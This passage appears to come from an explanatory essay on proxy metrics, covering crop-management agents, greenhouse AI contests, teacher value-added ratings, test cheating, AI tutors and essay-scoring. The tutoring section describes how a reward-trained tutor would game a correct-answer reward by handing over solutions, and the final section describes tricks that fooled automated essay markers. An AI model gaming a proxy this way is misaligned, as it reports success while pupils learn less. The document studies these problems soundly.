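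Adding leaching to the objective did not help either. Under the agent trained on it, 39 kg leached, slightly more than under the agent trained on profit. It also scored slightly lower than the profit-trained agent on its own objective, 1,651 against 1,673. Tao and colleagues evaluated one trained agent for each objective and warn that it may not be the best training could produce, so a difference this small probably reflects chance. In this field, accounting for the price of inputs had already removed most of the leaching.

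All these figures come from one simulated season in which the guide's schedule was very wasteful. Optimizing for profit would remove less waste on a farm that already used its inputs carefully.

### Harms that a farmer cannot see

Farmers cannot easily measure leaching, which makes it hard to include in an objective outside a simulator. Tao and colleagues trained agents that read 28 variables each day, but a farmer could readily obtain only 12 of them, such as temperature and soil moisture. When they trained an agent directly on those 12, it always ended up applying no fertiliser or water. They then trained a program to use the same 12 readings to copy the choices of an agent that read all 28. In Florida this copy earned $1,408, 1.2% less than the original.

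A program can learn in a simulator to limit leaching, a harm that nobody will measure in the field. Its success depends on the simulator modelling leaching correctly, and a farm's records of fertiliser, water and yield could not reveal a mistake.

Another option is to penalise fertiliser use, as *CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021) did for winter wheat in the Netherlands. The agent chose a dose once a week. It earned reward for grain beyond what an unfertilised field would have produced, and lost β for every kilogram of fertiliser. Setting β to about 1 roughly matched Dutch prices at the time, but *CropGym* set it to 10 to reduce environmental damage. The agent scored higher than standard practice in three of four test years, but harvested somewhat less in two of the four. The quantity of fertiliser is easy to record, but it is another proxy, since the damage from a kilogram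 depends on when the farmer applies it and how much rain follows.

Solow and colleagues instead penalised the harm directly. They rewarded an agent for its potato yield and deducted 10,000 points whenever rain or irrigation washed fertiliser off the surface. Run-off became less common when the agent could observe both the rainfall and the amount of fertiliser on the soil, but it still occurred on some days despite the very large penalty.

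Charging for inputs can also make an agent too cautious. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to manage crops in three simulators. In one of them, when inputs cost money and the model answered without first reasoning in writing, training often stalled with the model doing almost nothing. Doing nothing avoids every cost, and an agent must get several decisions right before fertiliser pays for itself. Versions that reasoned first did much better. One of these, trained on yield alone, also did well when its instructions changed to profit, water stewardship or nutrient stewardship, although training on several objectives gave a modest advantage on all three. A model that reads its objective as text need not keep pursuing the one it was trained on, though someone still has to specify the right objective.

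### Putting a price on environmental harm

Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Agri-SCHOLAR*, tried to include the environment more fully. Their system gives maize farmers weekly advice on fertiliser and irrigation, and its objective is

adjusted profit = grain revenue − production costs − environmental penalty

They calculated the penalty from *shadow costs*, which are prices an analyst assigns to harms nobody pays for. In dollars adjusted for local purchasing power, these were $1.24 per kilogram of leached nitrogen, $0.75 per millimetre of water that drained below the roots, and $7.47 per kilogram of carbon lost from the soil. The penalty also included charges for waterlogging and for giving the crop more nitrogen than it needed.

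Each week, a language model reads agronomic guidance and sets minimum and maximum doses for the current stage of growth. A search program then tries many schedules within those limits. A crop simulator runs each one to harvest, using the weather so far, an imperfect seven-day forecast, and the record of a similar past year for the rest of the season. The system issues only the current week's advice from the best schedule, then plans again the following week.

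Charan and colleagues tested this on 11 simulated seasons, from 2015 to 2025, in an irrigated and a rain-fed region of South Asia. After the system had made its decisions, they replayed each season with the true weather. They compared the results with those of the region's standard advice, a fixed calendar of fertiliser and irrigation.

| Average change from standard advice | Irrigated region | Rain-fed region |
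|---|---|---|
| Yield | +15.2% | +22.4% |
| Adjusted profit | +17.2% | +22.8% |
| Environmental penalty | −46.1% | −2.8% |

In the irrigated region, nitrate leaching and drainage each fell by about 53%. Charan and colleagues suggest that the penalty barely changed in the rain-fed region because most drainage there comes from rain, which no fertiliser or irrigation schedule can change. Part of the gain in both regions comes from comparing a system that adapts each week with a fixed calendar. A real farmer might skip a scheduled irrigation after a storm.

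In the irrigated region, the shadow cost of nitrogen leaching was too small to have much influence on adjusted profit. The system leached an average of about 22.5 kg of nitrogen per hectare, which at $1.24 a kilogram adds only $28 to the penalty, while adjusted profit averaged $7,025. The shadow cost of drainage was probably more important. It was six times the price of irrigation water, so it strongly discouraged overwatering, and water that stays near the roots does not carry nitrate away. Much of the reduction in leaching may therefore have been a side effect, as it was in Florida.

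Charan and colleagues based their shadow costs on published estimates and their own judgement, and they plan to refine them. For soil carbon, they used an estimate of the damage carbon dioxide does to the climate, which leaves out what the farmer loses in later years when the soil holds less water and fewer nutrients. The penalty applies only when soil carbon falls, so a plan gets no credit for improving the soil.

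### What happened without agronomic limits

To find out how much the language model's limits mattered, Charan and colleagues reran the experiment for the irrigated region with loose limits that were the same every week, and again with no upper limit on either input.

| Limits on doses | Yield (kg/ha) | Adjusted profit ($/ha) | Production costs ($/ha) | Environmental penalty ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
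| Set weekly by the language model | 7,461 | 7,025 | 470 | 267 |
| Loose and fixed | 7,615 | 7,200 | 401 | 321 |
| None | 7,083 | 1,683 | 4,451 | 1,234 |

Without limits, average adjusted profit fell by 76%, and four of the 11 seasons ended in a loss. The worst was 2019, when the system applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare and about six metres of water in the first week. It had projected an adjusted profit of about $6,421. Under the actual weather, 3,271 kg of nitrate leached away and the season ended with a loss of $2,887.

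This objective did include prices for nitrogen, water and leaching, so the failure differs from the one in Florida. The search program maximised a forecast of adjusted profit, and the forecast was badly wrong. Charan and colleagues describe large early doses as a bet that heavy rain will not follow. The search also tried only fewer than a hundred schedules at a time from an unlimited range, so it may have missed much better ones. The result is good evidence that the system needed limits, but it does not show that stronger optimisation of an environmental objective does harm.

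The loose limits raised yield by 2.1% and adjusted profit by 2.5%, but they also raised the environmental penalty by 20.1%. Charan and colleagues regard the gains as an artefact of the simulator, because some of the plans made no practical sense. In 2024 the system recommended 2.8 kg of nitrogen per hectare in one week, too little to spread evenly with ordinary equipment. In 2019 it put 190 kg on the field at planting, when seedlings have almost no roots to absorb it. That much fertiliser near a germinating seed can also injure it, which the simulator does not model.

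The loosely limited version still did better on the system's own objective, adjusted profit, which already subtracts the environmental penalty. It gained about $160 from extra grain and $68 from lower costs, against an additional penalty of $54. With the same plans, it would do worse only if the shadow costs were more than four times as high. Anyone who objects to the extra environmental damage would have to argue that the prices are much too low, or that money is the wrong way to compare the two versions.

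With loose limits, adjusted profit typically varied by about $1,800 from season to season, about ten times the $175 difference between the two versions' averages. Average leaching and drainage were only about 5% or 6% higher with the loose limits, so most of the additional penalty came from the other charges. The impractical doses are better evidence against the loose limits than the totals are.

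### Competing in real greenhouses

The experiments so far took place in simulators. Wageningen University & Research, a Dutch agricultural institution, has run a competition with real plants, the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, since 2018. Each team's software controls the light, heat, carbon dioxide and water in a 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment. The main objective has been net profit rather than yield.

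*Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart et al., 2020) reports that in the first round, when the crop was cucumbers, the winning software produced 6% more saleable fruit and 17% more net profit than experienced growers. It also describes the second round, in which five teams grew cherry tomatoes for about six months while Dutch growers managed a sixth compartment by hand.

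According to Elings, de Zwart and colleagues in *Analyses of results*, net profit counted for 50% of the points in the second round and sustainability for 20%. Judging by the jury's points, the remaining 30% was for the quality of each team's AI strategy. Sustainability meant the heat, electricity, carbon dioxide, water and nutrients that a team used per kilogram of top-grade tomatoes.

All five teams beat the growers. The six compartments made profits of between €3.10 and €6.86 per square metre, so if the growers made the least, the best team more than doubled their profit. Three of the teams made between €3.19 and €3.59, much closer to the lowest figure. Each team had only one compartment, so luck could account for small differences.

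Elings and colleagues found that different strategies produced similar total harvests but used very different amounts of resources. Heat use ranged from 12.8 to 33.0 megajoules per kilogram of tomatoes. Someone who compared only the harvests would have missed this difference, and profit reflected it only weakly, because at the competition's price for heating it came to about 17 cents a kilogram.

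Even so, the jury ranked the five teams in the same order for sustainability as for net profit. This fits the result from Florida, where an objective that charged for inputs also reduced waste. Similarly, in the third round, with lettuce, the American team Koala made the highest net profit without LED lighting while saving heat and carbon dioxide, according to HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

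The fourth round, in autumn 2024, used dwarf tomatoes, which shops sell as potted plants. Customers buy them mainly for their appearance, according to Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*. The organisers could not find a clear way to measure appearance from photographs or weight, so they based each plant's price on the weight and dry-matter content of its ripe fruit. A plant with less than a third of its fruit red was priced at zero. The objective was profit per square metre per day.

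The winner was IDEAS, a team from Zhejiang University in China. In Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), Maree attributes the victory to IDEAS packing its pots almost twice as densely as most other teams. Growers normally move the pots apart as the plants grow, so that every leaf gets light and the plants keep a good shape. The competition showed that a good fruit harvest does not require this extra spacing.

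This discovery was useful for anyone who sells the fruit. Maree and colleagues calculate that the best algorithm's yield was equivalent to 45 kg per square metre per year, more than commercial growers get from tall cherry tomato plants. But customers who buy potted plants are also paying for their shape, and Maree and colleagues note that crowded plants can grow stretched and top-heavy and fall over easily. The scoring did not count plant shape, so the winning strategy might have done worse in the market that the price was meant to represent. Nobody has tested this, because the organisers had no measure of appearance.

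The fourth round also had no human growers for comparison, so its results can't show whether software still outperforms people. An algorithm by Maree and colleagues ran the sixth compartment instead. The organisers added bonus points for sound decisions about biological pest control, but these only changed the order of the teams in second to fourth place. Wageningen University & Research announced a fifth round for 2026 on the competition's web page, *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

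### What else yield leaves out

A yield figure leaves out the farmer's income as well as pollution, and income can move in a different direction from the harvest. In Tao and colleagues' second test, near Zaragoza in Spain, the agent trained on profit harvested about 5% less maize than local farmers' usual practice but earned 55% more, mainly because it used less than half as much water. In Charan and colleagues' simulation of 2019, all three versions of the system harvested exactly 6,927 kg per hectare, but adjusted profit was about $6,570 with the language model's limits and −$2,887 with no limits.

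These calculations treat the price of grain as fixed. Charan and colleagues used a government support price, which is reasonable for a single farm. If thousands of farms followed the same advice and harvested a fifth more maize, the market price might fall, and some of the benefit would pass from farmers to buyers.

Farmers also care about risk, because one bad season can put a family into debt even if the average is good. With the language model's limits, adjusted profit in the irrigated region ranged from $3,753 in the worst season to $10,745 in the best. The worst season under the loose limits was slightly better, at $4,231. The system's objective ignores this risk because it has no term for the spread of outcomes. The system also tests each plan against a single guess at the coming weather, so a plan that does well in most years and fails badly in a few can look safe.

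Soil condition matters over decades, but most of these agents plan for a single season. If an agent's reward ends at harvest, leaving fertile soil for the following year doesn't increase that reward unless the designers add a term like Charan and colleagues' penalty for lost carbon. Another solution is a longer planning period, because poor soil then reduces later harvests and the reward that depends on them. In one of Gui and colleagues' tasks, the agent chooses between maize and soybeans over 19 years, in a simulator that tracks the soil between seasons. The objective is gross revenue, so soil counts only as far as it affects sales in that period. Longer periods also make learning harder. When Solow and colleagues trained agents to grow jujube, a fruit tree, over three seasons, none matched a simple routine of regular fertiliser and water.

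Yield also measures the weight of food, not its quality. In the cherry tomato competition, Hemming and colleagues linked the price to sweetness because growers, when adjusting the nutrients, must choose between more fruit and fruit that sells for a higher price. Sweetness is only part of quality. The organisers also calculated a flavour score from sweetness, acidity, juice, firmness and fruit size, but it did not affect the price.

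None of these objectives included nutritional value. Tao and colleagues' simulator tracks the share of nitrogen in the grain, a rough guide to protein, but none of their five reward functions used it. Whether a larger harvest is less nutritious depends partly on the measure. If yield rises by 20% while protein falls from 10% of the grain to 9%, the field produces 8% more protein in total, but a person who eats the same amount of bread or porridge gets 10% less protein. Total protein matters more where people do not have enough to eat, and protein per serving matters more where they have enough grain but a poor diet.

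Plant breeding could produce similar side effects more slowly. A plant has limited sugar and nitrogen to divide among its grain, roots and defences against disease. A breeder who keeps only the highest-yielding plants in each generation might weaken the roots or defences without noticing. But these traits may also improve along with yield, since a plant that resists disease often yields more. The breeder could not tell which had happened from yields in well-watered, disease-free trial plots, because plants with weak roots or defences would do just as well there.

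## Test scores and the behaviour they reward

Weighing a maize harvest does not change how the maize grows, but teachers and pupils know that someone will count the marks and can change what they do in response. This is the adversarial effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. Education offers unusually good evidence about this effect, because researchers can often give pupils another test that nobody had a reason to prepare for.

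### How a value-added model rates a teacher

Ranking teachers by their pupils' average marks would mostly reward those whose pupils were already doing well. A *value-added model* tries to remove this advantage by predicting each pupil's score and crediting the teacher with the difference. A simple version is

this year's score = *a* × last year's score + *b* × pupil traits + teacher effect + error

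The traits might include age, family poverty and whether the pupil is still learning English. Statisticians estimate *a*, *b* and the teacher effects from the records of thousands of pupils. If the model predicts an average of 62 marks for a class of 25, and the class averages 65, the estimated teacher effect is three marks. Users of the model take this to be how much the teacher raised the class's average score compared with what an average teacher would have achieved.

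That interpretation assumes that classes do not differ in other ways that affect scores. A principal might give the most disruptive pupils to the most patient teacher. If last year's scores and the recorded traits do not fully reflect the disruption, the model will underestimate the teacher. Luck also affects class averages. If individual scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 marks, the average for 25 pupils will typically differ by 10/√25, or 2 marks, even with an average teacher. A gain of three marks is therefore weak evidence of good teaching.

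### The Houston teachers' lawsuit

Houston's school district began rating teachers this way in 2011, using the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a proprietary program from the software company SAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance. The district rated a teacher "well above" average if the resulting index was at least 2, and "well below" if it was less than −2.

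The index reflects both how far a teacher differs from the average and how confident one can be that the difference is real. The teacher with 25 pupils in the example would have an index of 3/2, or 1.5. A teacher with 100 pupils and the same three-mark gain would have a standard error of 1 and an index of 3, and so would receive a higher rating. If 1,000 teachers were all exactly average and the standard errors were correct, about 23 would still score below −2 and get the lowest rating by bad luck.

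From 2012 to 2014, the district based half of each teacher's appraisal on pupil performance. It classed teachers with an index of −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. It also judged principals on whether the district met this goal. The share of "ineffective" teachers who left rose from 20.3% to 25.0% over three school years.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores it received. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. The district told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that they could lose their jobs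 without a fair chance to find errors in their scores.

But the judge rejected the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and the teachers' own expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, had agreed that EVAAS scores correlate with effectiveness. Rothstein was asked about effectiveness defined as a teacher's impact on standardised test scores, so his answer does not show whether the tests measure what pupils should learn.

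The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to adjust their ratings of classroom teaching to agree with the EVAAS scores. The district denied this, and the judge found that the evidence did not settle the matter. If the allegation was true, the ratings were no longer an independent check on the scores.

The case was one of more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed at about the same time, according to Education Week (2017). The district had already dropped EVAAS in 2016. In October 2017 it agreed not to use the method and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017).

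### Why a bonus can draw effort away from other work

Paying for results could do harm even if the scores are free of errors and teachers accept them, as Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Teaching is one of their examples.

For example, a teacher might have ten hours a week to divide between exam practice and discussions that teach pupils to reason, which the exam does not test. The gain from each activity is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour helps more than the tenth. A teacher who cares equally about both gains will spend five hours on each. If the school introduces a bonus that makes exam gains worth twice as much to the teacher as gains in reasoning, the best split for the teacher becomes eight hours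 of exam practice and two of discussion.

| | Exam practice (hours) | Discussion (hours) | Exam gain | Reasoning gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Bonus, same total hours | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Bonus, 12 hours in total | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 4.65 |

If the teacher still works ten hours, the exam gain rises by 26% and the reasoning gain falls by 37%, leaving pupils slightly worse off. But the bonus might also persuade the teacher to work longer. In this example, pupils break even at 11.1 hours and are better off at 12. Whether the bonus is worthwhile depends on how much effort it adds compared with how much it diverts.

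Holmström and Milgrom also consider a worker who cares only about total hours, not how they are divided between two tasks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all the effort away from the other. If the neglected task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary, even when the measured task is easy to reward.

American states adopted test-based rewards and penalties during the late 1980s and 1990s, partly to bring business practices into schools. A VoxEU column calls it ironic that economists were then trying to explain why private firms rarely tie pay to objective measures.

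### How teachers responded when scores mattered

#### Cheating

The most direct way to raise a score is to change the answers. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for this in Chicago's public schools, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standard test between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classes whose scores rose unusually sharply one year, then rose only slightly or fell the next. The classes also had to show suspicious answer patterns, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

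Either feature can occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how often honest classes would show both. If 2% of honest classes have the rise and fall, 5% have odd answers, and the two are unrelated, then one honest class in 1,000 would have both. If 12 classes out of 1,000 have both, about 11 of them probably involve cheating.

Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that a teacher or administrator cheated in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. The true figure may be higher, because the method misses some cheating. To test the method, they altered six answers for half the pupils in a class. It detected just over half of the crude alterations and about a third of the more careful ones. It also cannot detect a teacher who gives pupils extra time.

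In 1996 the district began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils, but not in other classes. It was most common in third grade, the only grade in which teachers could give the test to their own pupils.

In spring 2002, the district let Jacob and Levitt choose classes for a closely supervised retest of 117 classrooms, which NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) describes. Scores in classes suspected of cheating fell by more than a full school year's worth of progress. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns did slightly better in reading than they had the first time. So some of the large gains were real, but no one could have distinguished them from the false ones using the original scores alone.

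#### Attention to pupils near the pass mark

Many accountability systems count how many pupils pass. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an hour of tutoring adds one mark. A school can gain a pass by tutoring a pupil on 58 for two hours, but would need 30 hours for a pupil on 30. Tutoring a pupil who already has 90 adds nothing to the count.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines how Chicago schools responded in 2002, when the federal No Child Left Behind Act attached consequences to a test that fifth-graders already took. It compares those pupils with fifth-graders from the previous year who had had similar scores in third grade. Scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for roughly the weakest fifth, and the evidence of gains among the strongest pupils was mixed. Chicago's 1996 reforms had produced a similar pattern, and comparisons between grades with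 different pass marks suggest that teachers shifted their attention to pupils near the mark for their grade.

A value-added score reduces this problem because a mark gained by a weak pupil counts as much as a mark gained by any other pupil. It still excludes the subjects and skills that the test doesn't cover.

#### Score inflation

An exam covers only part of a subject, and often a predictable part. Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the exam always tests the same 20. At first, a class knows 12 of these 20 and 48 of the other 80, so its exam score of 60% matches its knowledge of the whole syllabus. After a year of drilling, it knows all 20 tested topics and scores 100%. If it now knows 44 of the other topics, its total has risen from 60 to 64, a much smaller gain than the 40-point rise in its score. If it knows only 36, its total has fallen to 56, despite the same exam score.

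In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues found inflation of this kind in a large urban district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, which scored about half a year below the level pupils had reached when that test still counted. Some of each year's score was evidently specific to the test teachers were preparing pupils for. The comparison does not show that pupils knew less mathematics than before, because the earlier scores on the old test were probably inflated too.

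Koretz and Barron (1998) compared Kentucky's high-stakes test with a national assessment that carried no consequences for schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* reports that mathematics scores rose about four times as much on the state test as on the national one. The gains on the national test suggest that some of the improvement was real.

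Accountability by itself can also raise learning. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, used the same national assessment to compare states where schools first faced consequences under the law with states where they already faced them. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by a little over a fifth of a *standard deviation*, the usual unit for comparing effects across tests. That would move a middle-ranked pupil past about 8% of other pupils. They found no gain in reading.

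### What value-added scores predict about adult life

The best evidence for value-added scores comes from pupils' outcomes many years later. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked school records for about 2.5 million children in a large American city to tax data. When a teacher with high value-added moved into a school, scores in that teacher's grade rose by about as much as the model predicted. This would be unlikely if the model were merely crediting some teachers for having better pupils.

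Pupils assigned to such teachers were also more likely to attend college and less likely to have children as teenagers. One year with a teacher one standard deviation better than average raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. The gain is small for one pupil, but Chetty and colleagues estimated that replacing a teacher from the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime earnings by about $250,000, discounted to its value at the time of the class.

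Rothstein (2017) disputes part of this in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Comment*. Using data from North Carolina, Rothstein reproduced the main result for test scores, but found that when a better teacher arrived, the incoming pupils also tended to have higher previous scores. After allowing for this, the value-added scores are moderately biased and the long-term effects are less certain.

The original estimates, even if right, come from years when the district did not reward or punish teachers for their pupils' scores. Chetty and colleagues warn that high stakes could weaken the relationship by leading to cheating or narrow teaching. Their results show that value-added was a fairly good proxy while nobody had much reason to manipulate it, but Houston's policy depended on it remaining a good proxy when teachers' jobs were at stake.

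Test scores also miss some of what good teachers do. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2018) measured how North Carolina's ninth-grade teachers affected their pupils' absences, suspensions, course grades and progress to the next grade. Teachers who improved these were often not the ones who raised test scores. Using both kinds of measure, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' effects on later outcomes, such as finishing high school, as with test scores alone.

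If teachers were appraised on students' behaviour as well as test scores, they could raise grades by marking generously and reduce suspensions by not reporting misconduct, as Jackson acknowledges. These measures might therefore fail as a basis for pay but still be useful for research, or for deciding which kinds of training work.

### AI help and the marks it raises

Pupils, like teachers, respond to marks. If homework counts towards a grade, a pupil can raise the grade by having a chatbot do the homework. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how this affects learning, run in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

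Some classes practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Others used a version that had guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest practised without AI. Everyone then took an exam without any help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

| Version | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
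|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

Practice marks alone would have made both versions look excellent. The researchers think that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hints prevented the harm, but, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions, this does not show that the tutor helped pupils to learn. Practice marks more than doubled with the tutor, but there was no measurable benefit in the exam.

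Something similar may have happened outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses records from an online mathematics course before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, unsupervised students finished word problems more quickly and appeared to do better on them. In supervised tests, students were no faster and did worse on word problems. The study used questions that the course had assigned at random to check what students remembered, which rules out one source of bias. But access to AI was not random, so other changes over the same years could explain some of the decline.

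### Trials that test pupils later

Contractor and Reyes (2026) report a more favourable result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later they took another test and wrote a new essay, again without help.

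Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. Their second essays were also somewhat better, though this result was less certain. Both groups studied for about the same time, but the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching, which may partly explain the difference.

The results varied with how students used the AI. A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted students by whether the AI had mainly explained things to them or mainly written for them. Students who had the AI write for them produced first essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but this advantage had disappeared a week later. Students who had asked for explanations wrote first essays that were hardly better than average, but kept most of their advantage on the test.

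This comparison is suggestive at best. Students chose how to use the AI, and only 9% of those who used it were in the group that had it do the writing, which is about seven people given the size of the experiment. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same conversations, it put 26% of them in that category.

Experiments that steer students towards one use or the other provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, students steered towards working with the AI, instead of having it do the work, scored higher on later tests. In the other two, a structured tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT, and written advice on good use did not improve exam results.

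Contractor and Reyes also compared 14 earlier experiments in which students took an unaided test. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Performance with AI can be misleading. In one of the 14 experiments, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, children learning to program did 1.67 standard deviations better during practice when they used an AI code generator, but no better than the others on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later, they had a possible advantage at modifying code.

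Recent trials in real courses have also tended to find benefits. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) is one example. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils in England who revised science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But about 31% of the pupils never took the final test, with more missing from the comparison group. If the missing pupils differed between the two groups, the result could be too high or too low.

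Few of these trials measure whether learning lasts. *StudentBench* (2026) found that an hour with an AI tutor and an hour with a human one produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate admission, but students took the final test immediately after the session. Google's tutoring model LearnLM did well in five British secondary schools, where human tutors approved most of its messages unchanged, but *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) calls for longer studies to see whether the gains last. An immediate test avoids the worst problem with practice marks, since pupils take it without help, but it is still a proxy for what they will know next year.

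### What a tutor can learn from a reward for correct answers

In the Turkish experiment, the pupils misused a chatbot that nobody had trained to raise their marks. A tutoring program that learns from rewards could find similar shortcuts itself. Suppose a developer rewards a program whenever a pupil answers correctly during a session. After a hint, 60% of pupils solve the problem, and 50% can solve a similar one a week later. If the program gives away the method and most of the working, 90% solve the problem, but only 30% can solve a similar one a week later. The reward depends only on answers during the session, so the program will learn to give away the method and most of the working.

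The tutoring program could also choose easier exercises, or keep setting a type of question the pupil has already mastered. These shortcuts can make the program's records inaccurate. *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a common method, uses each right or wrong answer to update an estimate of whether a pupil has learned a skill. If the program supplied the answer, the estimate still rises, and the program may move the pupil on too soon.

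Rewarding replies that people like does not solve the problem. Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* that developers usually train language models on people's preferences between single replies, which works poorly for a tutoring session with many turns. A stuck pupil may prefer the full solution at every turn and learn little from the session.

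Several developers have therefore changed the reward. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutor for the *normalised learning gain*, which is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (chance of success after − chance of success before) / (1 − chance of success before)

A pupil who goes from a 40% chance of solving a problem to a 70% chance has a gain of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. So does one who goes from 90% to 95%. The formula reduces the incentive to concentrate on pupils with the most room to improve. If the pupil gets worse, the tutor's score is the fall in the chance of success.

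This reward alone would still favour giving away the solution, because a pupil who has just seen it can probably repeat it. Another language model therefore also reads the conversation, and the tutor passes only if it has taught nothing false and has neither handed over the solution nor left the pupil with only a trivial step.

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) likewise compares solutions before and after a lesson and has a judge look for leaked answers. It uses a language model as the student in training conversations, which makes training inexpensive, but the tutor may learn what helps a simulated pupil that does not get bored or forget the lesson by the following week. *PEARL* (2026) divides the reward among several criteria, including accuracy, emotional support and how much the pupil has to take in at once. A single trick is less likely to satisfy all of these,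 but each score is still a judge's opinion of the conversation and does not measure what a child learned.

An AI tutor can also withhold answers for too long. A pupil who has been stuck for twenty minutes may learn more from a worked solution than from another hint. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), no earlier study had examined whether guided AI tutors change their approach when a pupil stays stuck.

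Another option is to improve the choice of exercises and leave the conversation with the chatbot unchanged. Chung, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, in a five-month programming course for high school students in Taipei. Their system treats correct answers as a coarse proxy for knowledge, and also considers how many serious attempts a student made and whether the student asked the chatbot about concepts or just for the answer. It uses these signals to estimate the student's current skill, likely maximum skill and speed of learning. It then simulates different sequences of exercises and picks the next exercise from the best sequence.

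Every student had the same chatbot, but a random half received exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard, while the rest received personalised exercises. Among the 770 students analysed, the personalised group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. The Hechinger Report notes that all the students had volunteered for the course, and that beginners benefited, while students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed order. The system still optimises a proxy, but it uses more evidence than a count of correct answers, and the researchers judged it by an exam that the software could not influence directly.

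### How people have fooled automated essay markers

Essays are harder to mark by computer than programming exercises. Ellis Page, who built the first well-known essay-marking program in the 1960s, called the real qualities of writing "trins", short for intrinsic, and the countable features that stood in for them "proxes". Essay length, for example, was a prox for fluency. Later programs have used many more features, and on ordinary essays they often agree with human markers about as well as two humans agree with each other.

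That agreement depends on people writing ordinary essays. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited experts to write essays that would mislead e-rater, a program from the American testing company ETS. The experts found it easier to get marks that were too high than too low. One of them got the top mark by writing a few paragraphs and repeating them 37 times. Two human markers also read each essay and were much harder to fool.

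Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with several students to build a program that writes nonsense essays. Their program, the BABEL Generator, takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical but meaningless sentences full of rare words. Several commercial marking programs gave its essays high scores. ETS researchers responded with a filter that recognises BABEL essays (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman replied that no candidate could run BABEL in an exam room. The more important weakness was that candidates could learn to add long words and stock phrases themselves, which Perelman says test-preparation companies already teach them to do.

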